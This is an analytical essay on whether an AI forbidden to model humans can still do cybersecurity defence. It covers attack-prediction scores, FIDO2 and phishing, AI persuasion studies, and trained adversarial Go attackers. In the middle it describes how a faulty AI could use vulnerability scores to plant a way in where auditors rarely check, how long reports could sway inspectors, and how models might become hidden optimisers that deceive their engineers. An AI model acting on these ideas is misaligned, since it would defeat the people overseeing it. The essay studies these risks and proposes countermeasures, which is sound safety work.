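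Unlike accidents, attackers respond to defences. A burglar might choose the house next door because this one has stronger walls. The guide calls this "threat shifting", and its forms include waiting, choosing another target, adding resources and changing the method. Threat shifting can make historical data misleading. If every company fixed the vulnerabilities with high EPSS scores, attackers might turn to those with low scores, and the model would need new data to reflect the change. EPSS version 3 became slightly less accurate over two years, though Empirical Security doesn't say whether attackers' responses were the cause.

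A rating of intent can take account of a new group that has threatened an organisation but not yet attacked anyone. It also depends much more on who gives it. NIST warns that experts may judge differently when a scale such as "low" to "high" lacks clear definitions. Bodeau and colleagues add that many adversaries show a mixture of levels, and that organisations handle such cases differently.

*Coming of Age*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, gives a practical reason to consider attackers' goals. Researchers have found security flaws throughout modern cars, which on their own would suggest a crisis. But someone who attacks a car probably wants to interfere with its driving, take personal data from it or steal it, and the article finds that attackers pursue only theft against the general public. Carmakers can therefore prioritise preventing theft and work on the other flaws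 over a longer period.

A mind-blind AI could reach much the same ranking from crime records, since few cyberattacks on cars have a purpose other than theft. It couldn't use those records to judge the article's further prediction that attacks on safety will become a problem once fleets of self-driving cars are on the roads, because those fleets don't exist yet. That prediction depends on what attacks such fleets would make possible and who would want to carry them out.

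### Is a predictor of attacks a motive model?

EPSS ranks attacks from features of the software and records of behaviour, without modelling what anyone wants or believes, so it doesn't fit the definition of a motive model. It also fails the test for a capability-only model, because if criminals switched from ransom to sabotage, the right scores would change even though the vulnerabilities and the attackers' capabilities had not.

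Data on which flaws attackers use contains traces of motive. Suppose attackers use 8% of the flaws that let them run code and 1% of those that only crash a program. These rates would partly reflect a preference for control over disruption. Someone who knew what attackers gain by running code could infer that preference, but an AI with no information about extortion could still use the rates to decide what to fix.

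But the rates don't contain enough information to replace a motive model. If a government banned ransom payments, an analyst could at least use a motive model to try to predict which attacks would become less common. The predictor would keep giving the old rates until its data included attacks made after the ban. Those rates reflect what attackers' motives led them to do under past conditions, so they are useful as long as those conditions last.

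EPSS is still a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's broad sense, because it predicts what people will do. Whether to permit it depends on why human models are banned. A table of attack rates couldn't plausibly be a person, so it raises no worry about simulated people. It also contains very little that would help an AI manipulate a particular operator.

The audit argument is a more serious objection, because the people who check an AI's work use these scores too. Security teams rely on EPSS to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, so an AI with access to the scores can predict which ones they will fix last. A faulty AI trying to keep a way into a system could choose a vulnerability with a low score. Inspectors could make this harder by also checking a random sample of low-scoring vulnerabilities.

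It also matters who trains the predictor. FIRST already publishes the scores, so operators could give a mind-blind AI one number for each vulnerability, and the AI would not need to study the attack records or online discussions used to produce them. If the AI trained its own predictor and searched widely for anything that improved the predictions, it might start to represent attackers' goals because they help predict attacks. Supplying finished scores is therefore much easier to allow than letting the AI learn to predict attackers itself.

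### Values from people and search by machine

Operators could supply the losses and probabilities while the AI finds the attacks and does the calculations. For instance, they might estimate that an attack through one flaw would cost them £100,000 and has a 1% chance of happening, and that an attack through another would cost £10,000 and has a 30% chance. The AI would multiply these numbers to get expected losses of £1,000 and £3,000, and rank the second flaw higher. It could do this without modelling why attackers prefer that flaw or why the operators value the data it exposes.

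This arrangement moves the reasoning about motives to people, but that reasoning remains part of the defence. The move still advances the purposes of the ban. An AI that receives the figures 2 and 6 in the guard example has a model of what the attacker wants, but the model is very small and an inspector can read all of it. The operators could also withhold those figures. The AI can calculate every row of the guard table from the defender's losses alone, and the operators can then pick the row that fits their view of the attacker, or 5/7 if they have no view.

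The quality of the result then depends on the numbers people supply. Suppose the operators estimate the loss from an attack on target 2 as 4, but the true loss would be 8. The 5/7 plan would then risk an expected loss of about 5.7, whereas placing the guard at target 1 with probability 5/9 would limit it to about 4.4. The AI can't notice this mistake if it doesn't understand what makes the target valuable. But it can report how much the plan would change if each number were different, so the operators know which estimates to check most carefully.

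The division is harder to maintain for large systems. People can discuss each row of a table with two targets, but not every way of protecting thousands of computers, so they have to give the AI a general rule, such as ranking by expected loss, and a source of probabilities, such as EPSS. This works well for published vulnerabilities, which have public scores based on many observed attacks. It works badly for a flaw the AI has just found in one company's private software, because EPSS has no score for it. The operators can estimate the probability themselves, which may take longer than the AI took to find the flaw. Alternatively, they can rank the flaw by loss and attacker cost, and accept that they will fix many flaws nobody would have attacked.

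## Can attacks that deceive people be analysed without modelling those people?

In a phishing attack, an attacker who can't guess Alice's password might email her a link to a copy of her bank's website and wait for her to type the password in. The Anti-Phishing Working Group reported over 890,000 phishing attacks in the third quarter of 2025 (cited in Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026, *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*). The attack works because Alice believes the copy is her bank's real website, so an AI might seem to need a model of her mind to analyse it. A ban on human models would rule out that model, because it covers the people an AI defends as well as their attackers.

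Much of the analysis can treat Alice the way the Dolev-Yao model treats Mallory, by listing what she could do but not why she would do it.

### People as parts of a protocol

Protocol designers usually assume that users do as they are told. Carl Ellison, a security researcher, introduced the "security ceremony", which extends a protocol to include what its designers left out. As *Towards a multidisciplinary framework for the design and analysis* explains, people take part in a ceremony alongside devices and communicate through speech and screens as well as over networks. If a bank relies on customers to check the site's address before logging in, that check becomes a step in the ceremony, and an analyst can ask what happens when someone skips it.

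Some researchers also describe the user's mind. *Layered Analysis of Security Ceremonies*, for example, considers how people's beliefs and cultural values expose them to different kinds of manipulation. In *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016) instead defined a human error as any departure from the steps the protocol assigns to a person, and deliberately ignored the person's intentions and reasons.

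People in their model can send, receive, join and split messages, but need a computer to encrypt or decrypt anything. An "infallible" human follows the protocol exactly. An "untrained" human may do any of the following at any time:

- make up a new value and remember it
- send anything they know to anyone, over any channel
- accept and remember anything that anyone sends them

These rules cover a user who types a password into the wrong window, one who obeys a stranger on the telephone and one who does nothing. A proof that holds for the untrained human also holds for every more careful user, because care only removes some of the possible runs. But the assumption is so severe that no protocol can keep secret anything an untrained human knows, because the attacker can get it by asking.

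Some people fall between these extremes because they don't know the protocol but always follow certain guidelines. Basin and colleagues formalised four of these guidelines, and their analysis discards every run in which a person breaks a guideline they are assumed to follow.

| Guideline | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NoTell | Never sends this kind of information to anyone | A private key |
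| NoTellExcept | Sends it only to one named party, over a channel that others can't read | A password |
| NoGet | Rejects this kind of information from everyone | A link to a software update |
| ICompare | Checks it against what they knew at the start | The details of a payment |

Basin and colleagues used Tamarin to compare six ways of logging in with a phone or similar device, assuming that the attacker controls the user's computer. In one of them, MP-Auth, the user should type the password only into the device. Tamarin proved the login secure for an infallible user, but found an attack on an untrained one, who may type the password into the computer anyway. The login was secure again if the untrained user followed the NoTellExcept rule for the password.

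Confirming a payment was harder to secure. The device shows the details and the user presses OK, but an untrained user may press it without reading them. None of the four guidelines, alone or combined, prevented this. Basin and colleagues replaced the OK button with a random code, shown next to the payment details, that the user has to type in. This makes the user look at the screen, but an untrained user can still copy the code without noticing that the payment is someone else's. The new version is secure only for users who follow ICompare.

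The untrained human is defined by what people are able to do, whereas a guideline is an assumption about how they usually behave. That assumption needs evidence about people to justify it, and the evidence is sometimes discouraging. Basin and colleagues cite experiments in which people were bad at identifying phishing websites even when told to look for them. A mind-blind AI could work out which guidelines a protocol needs, and its operators could then judge whether customers would follow them. *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* makes this kind of search systematic by ordering combinations of four human threats and checking each against the security properties.

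### A one-time code and a security key

Suppose Alice's bank is at bank.example and Mallory runs a copy of its site at bank-login.example. The bank protects accounts with a password and a one-time code. Mallory gets in as follows:

1. Alice opens the false site and types her password.
2. Mallory enters the password at the real site.
3. The bank sends a six-digit code to Alice's phone.
4. The false site asks for the code, and Alice types it in.
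5. Mallory enters the code at the real site before it expires.

The bank accepts the code from anyone who has it and can't tell that it passed through another site. *Is FIDO2 Passwordless Authentication a Hype or for Real?* (2022) calls this attack real-time phishing.

Now suppose the bank uses a security key, a small device that creates a separate pair of cryptographic keys for each website. The private key stays on the device and the bank stores the public one. FIDO2, the main standard for this kind of login, also covers passkeys, which can be stored on an ordinary phone. Mallory tries the same attack:

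1. Alice opens the false site, and Mallory starts a login at the real one.
2. The bank sends Mallory a random challenge, c, to sign.
3. The false site passes c to Alice's browser and asks for a signature.
4. The browser adds the address it is connected to, bank-login.example.
5. The security key refuses to sign, because Alice registered it for bank.example.

*State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) gives the example of a site at g00gle.com, which can't get a signature for google.com. Even if the device did sign at bank-login.example, its signature would cover (c, bank-login.example), and the bank accepts only (c, bank.example). Mallory can't change the signed address without the private key. Including the address serves the same purpose as including Bob's name in Lowe's repair of the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

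Alice may be convinced that she is at her bank's website and press every button Mallory asks her to. She can give him the code, which she knows, but not the private key, which she doesn't know. The analysis depends on what information she has and which device she is using, not on what she believes.

Such an analysis needs the right security property. Basin and colleagues found that codes sent by text message authenticated even an untrained user. But their property required only that the user had recently taken part, and Alice takes part in Mallory's attack by typing in the code. Jacomme and Kremer (2018) pointed out in *An extensive formal analysis of multi-factor authentication protocols* that this property misses attacks in which the user and the attacker both try to log in and only the attacker succeeds.

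Jacomme and Kremer used a stronger property, and represented phishing by letting the attacker choose which site the user starts to log in to. They used more than 6,000 runs of ProVerif to analyse phishing combined with malware and with users who confirm things without reading them. They found that Google's codes and prompts, and U2F, an earlier FIDO standard for security keys, didn't authenticate what the user was trying to do. An attacker could therefore replace a simple login with a password reset, or with a login that makes the site trust that computer in future. In the journal version, *An Extensive Formal Analysis of Multi-factor Authentication Protocols*, they showed in a laboratory that their attacks were feasible.

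### Security keys in use and in proofs

In 2018, Google told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had had a work account successfully phished since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys. In 2019, it reported that over a year of attacks against its users, codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, while no one who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. Google sells security keys, and people who choose to use them are probably more careful than average. The employee figure also has no comparison group and counts only attacks that Google noticed. Still, the results are what we would expect from the analysis of the two logins.

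Formal analyses have found limits that don't depend on users being gullible. In *A Formal Analysis of the FIDO2 Protocols*, Guan, Li and colleagues generated 78,336 test cases for ProVerif to find the weakest assumptions under which each of FIDO2's security goals holds. They found that records leaked from one website don't endanger a user's account at another. But the login is not secure if Mallory has malicious software in place of Alice's browser that can communicate with both her security key and the bank. The software can get the security key to sign a challenge from a login that Mallory started elsewhere. They also found that an attacker between the browser and the security key can learn the PIN that unlocks the device, because neither checks the other's identity when they agree on an encryption key.

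In *Privacy and Security of FIDO2 Revisited* (2025), Barbosa, Boldyreva and colleagues proved that if a server accepts a login with a registered credential, the device that created the credential took part in the login. But during registration, malware without special privileges can replace the device's new public key with the attacker's. Some earlier proofs did not account for this attack because they assumed that servers could recognise each device, or that attackers only listened during registration. Barbosa and colleagues proved that a small addition to the device's replies would prevent the replacement.

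The check on the website's identity is essential. *Formal Analysis of the FIDO 1.x Protocol* proved that, without one of U2F's optional features, a web server could impersonate a user to a third party. Guan and colleagues say that FIDO2 requires the check whose absence allowed that attack. Berladskyy and Aßmuth reviewed known and new attacks on passkeys and concluded that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true", because successful attacks take substantial effort and resources.

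A mind-blind AI could find all of these faults, because they concern software, devices and the order of messages. But Jacomme and Kremer had to assume that users avoid phishing while they register a security key. They noted that no guarantee would be possible if Alice could register one through Mallory's site.

### When the user has the authority to cause the loss

People lose security keys, so a bank needs a way to register a new key without the old one. If a text message is enough, Mallory can steal the account through the recovery process without the security key. If the customer has to speak to a clerk, the clerk becomes part of the ceremony, and an untrained clerk may register a new key for anyone who asks. The bank can require two clerks, make the customer wait a week while it sends warnings to the old address, or accept only a spare key that the customer registered earlier. An AI can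 check each of these rules without modelling anyone. But a customer who has lost every key and document will be locked out permanently unless somebody is allowed to judge whether they are telling the truth, and Mallory can try to deceive that person.

Authorised payment fraud is harder still. Suppose Mallory phones Alice, says he is from her bank's fraud team, and persuades her to move £20,000 to a "safe account" that belongs to him. She logs in to the bank's real site with her security key, enters the payment and confirms it.

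No part of the protocol has failed. Basin and colleagues' property for payments requires that any order the bank accepts as Alice's is one she sent, and she sent this one. Of the six methods they compared, only Phoolproof satisfied the property with an untrained user. The user enters the payment on a trusted device, which signs it, and the device would sign this payment too. ICompare wouldn't help either. Basin and colleagues assumed that the details a user notes on paper reflect what the user intends, but Alice has written down the account number Mallory gave her.

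Suppose Alice instead pays £20,000 to a builder whose account is also new to the bank. The two payments may then differ only in the name and number of the account, so a rule about messages could block one and allow the other only by luck. Alice, however, is right about who the builder is and wrong about who Mallory is. The bank could check a list of accounts that criminals have already used, which requires no psychology, but Mallory can open a new one.

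If Mallory threatens Alice, even her beliefs don't distinguish the two cases, because she knows exactly whom she is paying. The bank could give her a second PIN that seems to work normally but raises an alarm. This would add an action to the protocol, but whether she would dare to use it with Mallory watching depends on her state of mind.

A capability-only analysis can still limit the loss. If Alice can send no more than £1,000 a day to new payees, a deception that lasts five days costs her at most £5,000, whatever Mallory tells her. But the limit also makes the builder wait 20 days for his money. It is too conservative in the same way as a car that leaves too large a gap in traffic. The daily limit doesn't cap the total loss unless the bank knows how long a deception can last, which again depends on Alice. Requiring a relative to approve large payments would protect her if Mallory deceived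 only one of them, but it would give the relative a say in how she spends her money.

### How persuadable should a defender assume people are?

Until recently, an attacker who wanted to persuade many people needed many skilled persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether AI changes this. They ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human persuader.

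Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the neutral chat, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7p and AI by about 21p.

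These results do not show that anyone is fully persuadable. The participants gave opinions and pennies, and nobody tried to get their passwords or savings. The conversations were in text and between strangers. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A fraudster, however, needs to be believed only until the payment goes through. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (0.05, where 1 is perfect).

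Small differences in persuasiveness can matter a lot when an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a company has 200 employees and each independently has a 1% chance of giving a persuasive stranger their login code. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. If a better persuader raises each employee's chance to 2%, it becomes about 98%. An AI could hold all 200 conversations at once.

For logins, defenders should assume that users are fully persuadable. Security keys make this assumption practical, and a login that is secure with an untrained user stays secure however persuasive attackers become. Applying the same assumption to payments would stop everyone from spending their own money. Banks therefore have to accept some risk and estimate how often customers will be deceived. Estimates based on human fraudsters may be too low if AI takes over the conversations with victims.

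One of the experiments suggests a defence that doesn't require a model of the listener. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before each reply, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to have come largely from how many factual claims it could make in a conversation, about 37 without these limits and 12 with them. A messaging service could impose similar limits on automated accounts. However, an attacker could move to another service, and the slower AI still changed people's minds about as much as the coached debaters.

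The same finding complicates the audit argument for banning human models. Kumar and Garrabrant reasoned that an AI with no model of its inspectors can't aim at their approval. But if volume alone persuades people, a long technical report full of claims might win inspectors over without any such aim. The evidence is indirect, because the AIs in the experiments were instructed to persuade and had learned from human writing. Inspectors could guard against this effect by limiting report length and checking a random sample of the claims.

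The ban hinders defenders most in payment fraud. An AI that could recognise from Alice's messages that someone was deceiving her might stop her £20,000 transfer, but it would need to know how people behave when they are deceived, and much of that knowledge would also help it deceive them. A mind-blind AI could hold the payment because it is large and the payee is new, but someone at the bank would then have to call Alice and find out why she is sending it.

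## Does searching for the strongest attack create a goal-directed attacker inside the AI?

An adversary model defines the attacker's goal as a formula. The AI has to run a search to find out whether an attack exists, and that search may produce something inside the AI that pursues the goal. A mind-blind AI could then contain an attacker even though its adversary model doesn't describe a mind.

### Proof, optimisation and training

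The board game Go gives a simple example of search by proof. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) calculates the exact value of a board, which is the margin by which Black wins if both sides play perfectly. Showing that a board is worth 3 points to Black takes one proof that Black wins when White receives 2.5 bonus points and another that White wins with 3.5. Each proof must cover every legal reply, however foolish, so it represents the opponent only as a set of moves. Tamarin treats the Dolev-Yao attacker in much the same way. The search produces a proof or an attack, and neither does anything until someone uses it.

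Numerical optimisation calculates the attacker's best choice, as in the case of the wind that blows an airship towards a cliff. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this for games with hidden information. It measures how exploitable a set of strategies π is with the formula

e(π) = average over players i of [ max uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ]

where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, π₋ᵢ is what the other players do, and the maximum covers every strategy π′ᵢ that player i could switch to. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for £1 a round, and each chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Neither gains on average, but either could gain 25p a round by always choosing paper, so e is 25p. A standard method called linear programming finds the best reply exactly, and the worst-case opponent it produces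 is a list of probabilities.

A trained attacker is a neural network that practises against a defender and receives a reward when the defender fails. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), for example, trains networks to feed misleading sensor readings to the controllers of a wind farm. If the problem were small enough, an engineer could instead treat the errors as a bounded disturbance and calculate the worst ones without training an attacker. Whether the search produces an attacker therefore depends more on the search method than on the problem.

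| Search | What the AI represents | What remains afterwards | Could it pursue the goal elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or exhaustive checking | Rules, partial runs and the security property | A proof or an attack | No, because someone else would have to carry out the attack |
| Numerical optimisation | How each permitted choice affects the result | A number, or a table of the worst choice in each state | No, unless someone connects the table to real controls |
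| Training an attacker | Whatever helps a network choose successful actions | A network that can act in new situations | Yes, if its actions also work outside the test and it can reach something there |

Some methods fall between these types. Pandya and colleagues, for example, used neural networks to approximate a worst-case calculation, and the networks remained afterwards. MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), looks for situations where game-playing programs fail, but doesn't train an attacker to find them.

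A trained attacker's possible actions limit the harm it can do. A Go attacker only chooses points on a board, so it is harmless anywhere else. But an attacker that types commands into a test computer could type the same commands into a real one. It is hard to predict whether it would, because training rewards it only for what it does in the test.

### Optimisers that nobody asked for

An AI might also run an optimiser that its designers didn't build. Hubinger discussed this possibility for "microscope AI", another of his eleven proposals. Engineers would train a model only to make predictions, check that it wasn't optimising anything, and then study what it had learned instead of letting it act. But he thought it quite likely that any model able to answer "what is the best action for agent A to take in state x" would have to run some sort of optimisation algorithm.

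Defenders often ask which sequence of actions by an attacker would do the most damage. Suppose an attack has ten steps, with four options at each step. A model can predict the result of one sequence without optimising anything, but to name the most damaging sequence, it has to optimise over 4¹⁰, or about a million, possibilities.

Hubinger listed three solutions. Designers could rule out such questions, make sure that the model estimates the answers without optimising, or make the questions safe in some other way. If designers ruled them out, engineers could still search for attacks by asking the model about one sequence at a time and having an ordinary program pick the worst result. The optimisation would then happen in code that people wrote and can read. This method would take about a million questions in the example, and far too many for a large system.

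Optimisation is not always dangerous. A program that finds the worst wind speed is optimising, but it stops when it has the answer. Hubinger worried about trained models that become optimisers themselves, perhaps with aims their designers didn't intend. Engineers would need tools to detect such a model before it learned to deceive them.

Hubinger's warning that a model confined to technical problems could build other models that are not confined applies to trained attackers. Suppose an AI trains an attacker to help it test a payment system. Inspectors who look inside the AI might find only engineering knowledge, while the attacker learns from the test data which customers ignore warnings. Hubinger thought that extending a model's safety guarantees to the models it creates was a general problem, and especially serious here.

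Hubinger saw two possible remedies. One is to prevent trained models from optimising at all. The other is to make any such optimisation "myopic", meaning that the model evaluates its output by a fixed standard and not by its later consequences. A Go attacker can't evaluate each move alone, because its traps take many moves to work. Its optimisation could still be limited to the current game, but Hubinger thought this weaker form of myopia might be much harder to verify.

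In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant described another way unexpected agents might arise. To predict what people will do, an AI can end up searching through possible reasoners for one that behaves like them. Some of those reasoners may choose actions for their consequences, and one of them might end up inside the AI with aims of its own. They therefore thought that an AI that models people is more likely to contain such an agent than one that doesn't, but only slightly.

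That estimate covers only the risk added by modelling people, and the total risk could be much larger. If the added risk is small, removing human models does little to prevent unexpected agents. Training an attacker also deliberately creates something that acts towards a goal, whether or not the AI models people.

### Attackers that beat superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches through possible continuations, guided by a neural network that rates possible moves and estimates who will win. It had learned by playing against itself, which took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

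The attacker began with a random network and trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the network's weights. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as it improved.

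The first attacker took about 20 processor-days to train and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so it couldn't pass early, and this attacker lost all its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a new attacker against the changed program, and it found a different weakness. In this "cyclic attack", KataGo surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones, and the attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside and captures it. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training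 KataGo. Even so, the attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games started from cyclic positions. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against an improved version of KataGo at 4,096 steps. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: later versions of KataGo with more of this training, another version put through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network.

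| Defence | Attacker | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 | New non-cyclic attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
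| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The 4% result shows that the defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the defender also beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against any fixed attacker takes few resources, but that new attackers kept finding variations that a human would handle easily. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% as much computation as its victim.

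*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that combines transformer layers with the layers Go programs normally use. In games started from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original cyclic attacker succeeded 70% of the time against an ordinary network and 24% of the time against the new one. But the paper tested only that fixed attacker, and Tseng and colleagues' defences had also done well until someone trained a new attacker.

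A trained attacker can prove that a program has a weakness but not that it is safe. Wang and colleagues therefore described such attackers as giving a lower bound on how exploitable a program is. Full-size Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to check one by one for a proof of safety.

### What the attackers learned about their opponents

During most of the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the attacker captured its ring. An observer could reasonably describe this as a false belief that the ring was safe. The attack depends on this mistake, but the attacker doesn't have to represent it as a belief. When the attacker looks ahead, it models KataGo's behaviour by using KataGo's network to predict its moves.

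The attacker's results against other programs also suggest that it learned weaknesses specific to KataGo. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, partly because it still chose moves based on how KataGo would reply. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also beat Leela Zero. Unlike the attacker, the expert seems to have learned the general idea that these programs misjudge rings.

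Other trained attackers are similarly specialised. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests 432 attackers against each of six defences, and the strongest 5% against one defence are mostly different from the strongest 5% against another. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which studies the bluffing game Liar's Poker, explains that a fairly small network can exploit an opponent that never changes because the opponent is then part of the environment, with regular responses the network can learn.

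An attacker that faces many opponents benefits more from working out which one it is playing. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains a model to attack other AI models, found that including many defenders encouraged the attacker to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. *StratFormer* (2026) goes further by giving a game-playing network a separate component for modelling its opponent. The network plays 250 hands in a row against the same opponent, so it can gather evidence about that opponent's habits. If its opponents were people, this component would be a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense.

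### Whether the ban covers an artificial attacker

The Go attacker complies with a ban on human models. Its opponent, KataGo, had learned by playing itself, and the attacker's reward depended on the result of the game, not on anyone's approval. The attacker did have some human knowledge, because KataGo's designers had given its network information about Go tactics and the attacker used the same design, but this wouldn't help it manipulate anyone.

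Yudkowsky's ban is broader because it covers minds in general, so an attacker that planned around its opponent's beliefs might violate it even if the opponent were a program. But the ban restricts what an AI may model, and an AI could build an attacker by training it, without modeling how it works, much as Wang and colleagues trained theirs without knowing what attack it would find.

An artificial attacker with a goal is therefore a separate hazard and needs its own rule. The two hazards overlap when an attacker trains against people or simulated people, or when people judge its success. Designers can avoid some of this overlap by calculating rewards with a program. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attackers and defenders in software security, does this for every reward instead of using a language model as the judge. An attacker built from a language model may still have learned about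 people from its earlier training text.

A rule against all trained attackers would make some weaknesses harder to find. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their trained attackers did. A narrower rule could require the AI to use proof or exact calculation where possible, limit trained attackers to actions that work only inside the test, and require the AI to ask permission before it trains another model.

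Operators could also delete each attacker after the test and keep a record of what it did. The Go expert's success suggests that such records can preserve the most useful discovery. But Tseng and colleagues built most of their new attackers by retraining old ones, so testing the next defence would probably take more training if the old attackers were deleted.

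## Can present AI systems do this work without using what they have learned about people?

The strongest AI systems for security work are language models, which learn by predicting text, most of it written by people and much of it about them. They therefore contain human models, in Kumar and Garrabrant's broad sense, before anyone gives them a task. A language model can't be a mind-blind AI, but its results give some idea of how much of the work requires knowledge of people. Engineers can also try to remove that knowledge or stop it from affecting the output.

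### Finding flaws in software

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws on their own. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams left their systems to work on the programs for about 143 hours. Together, the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and repaired 25%. The average cost was about $152 per task.

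The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, while *SoK*, a later analysis of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports 25, of which the systems repaired 12. The systems had no human help during the final, but people had prepared a lot beforehand. The organisers supplied small programs that feed test inputs to the software, and five teams had already collected useful inputs.

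Zhang and colleagues also tried to find the planted flaws by fuzzing, an older method that runs a program on many altered inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing doesn't need a language model or any information about people. It found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C programs and 4 of the 23 in Java programs). The competing systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, which Zhang and colleagues mostly credit to language models. Random changes rarely produce a valid PDF file, for instance, or an input that still triggers the flaw after the program decodes it, but a language model can read the code and work out what the input must look like. In 15 of the 22 cases, the systems also knew which code had just changed.

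None of these obstacles involves what anyone believes or wants. A model needs to know about file formats and programming languages, but today's models learned about these and about people from the same text. The contest therefore doesn't show whether a model could learn the technical part alone.

After the contest, the teams ran their systems on software in everyday use. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They had to adapt the systems to write reports that people could easily read, which the contest's scoring program had not required.

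The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack systems. Its tests require both finding a flaw and exploiting it, two steps that Epoch AI distinguishes. One set has 95 tasks, such as breaking weak cryptography or working out what disguised malware does. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each solved a little over 70% of the expert-level tasks in the spring of 2026, according to The Decoder. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could exploit weakly defended systems, and that tests on undefended networks would soon be too easy to show which of the best models is stronger.

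AISI then built a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

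The network also had no real users, so the models had nobody to deceive. The models may still have used what they knew about administrators, such as the passwords people tend to choose, and a success rate can't show whether they did.

### Writing protocol models

Before a tool such as Tamarin can check a protocol, someone has to turn a written description into formal rules and security properties. In *MASTA*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026) divided this work among three language-model agents. One writes the rules, another writes the properties, and the third reads Tamarin's results and chooses which agent works next. They compared MASTA with three general coding agents on 10 protocols and 139 variations of them. The scores below are out of 100.

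| Measure | MASTA, using Qwen 3.5-plus | OpenCode, using Qwen 3.5-plus | Codex, using GPT-5.5 | Claude Code, using Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol steps match an expert's | 83 | 76 | 62 | 72 |
| Security properties match an expert's | 70 | 43 | 59 | 64 |
| Tamarin reaches the same verdicts | 57 | 53 | 53 | 59 |
| Tamarin exposes the planted flaws | 100 | 87 | 96 | 75 |

The perfect score for planted flaws is less impressive than it looks, because Tamarin only had to reject one of the properties that the flaw should break, and an unrelated mistake in the model could also cause that rejection. The scores for matching verdicts suggest that such mistakes are common, although they also fall when a proof is shorter than the expert's.

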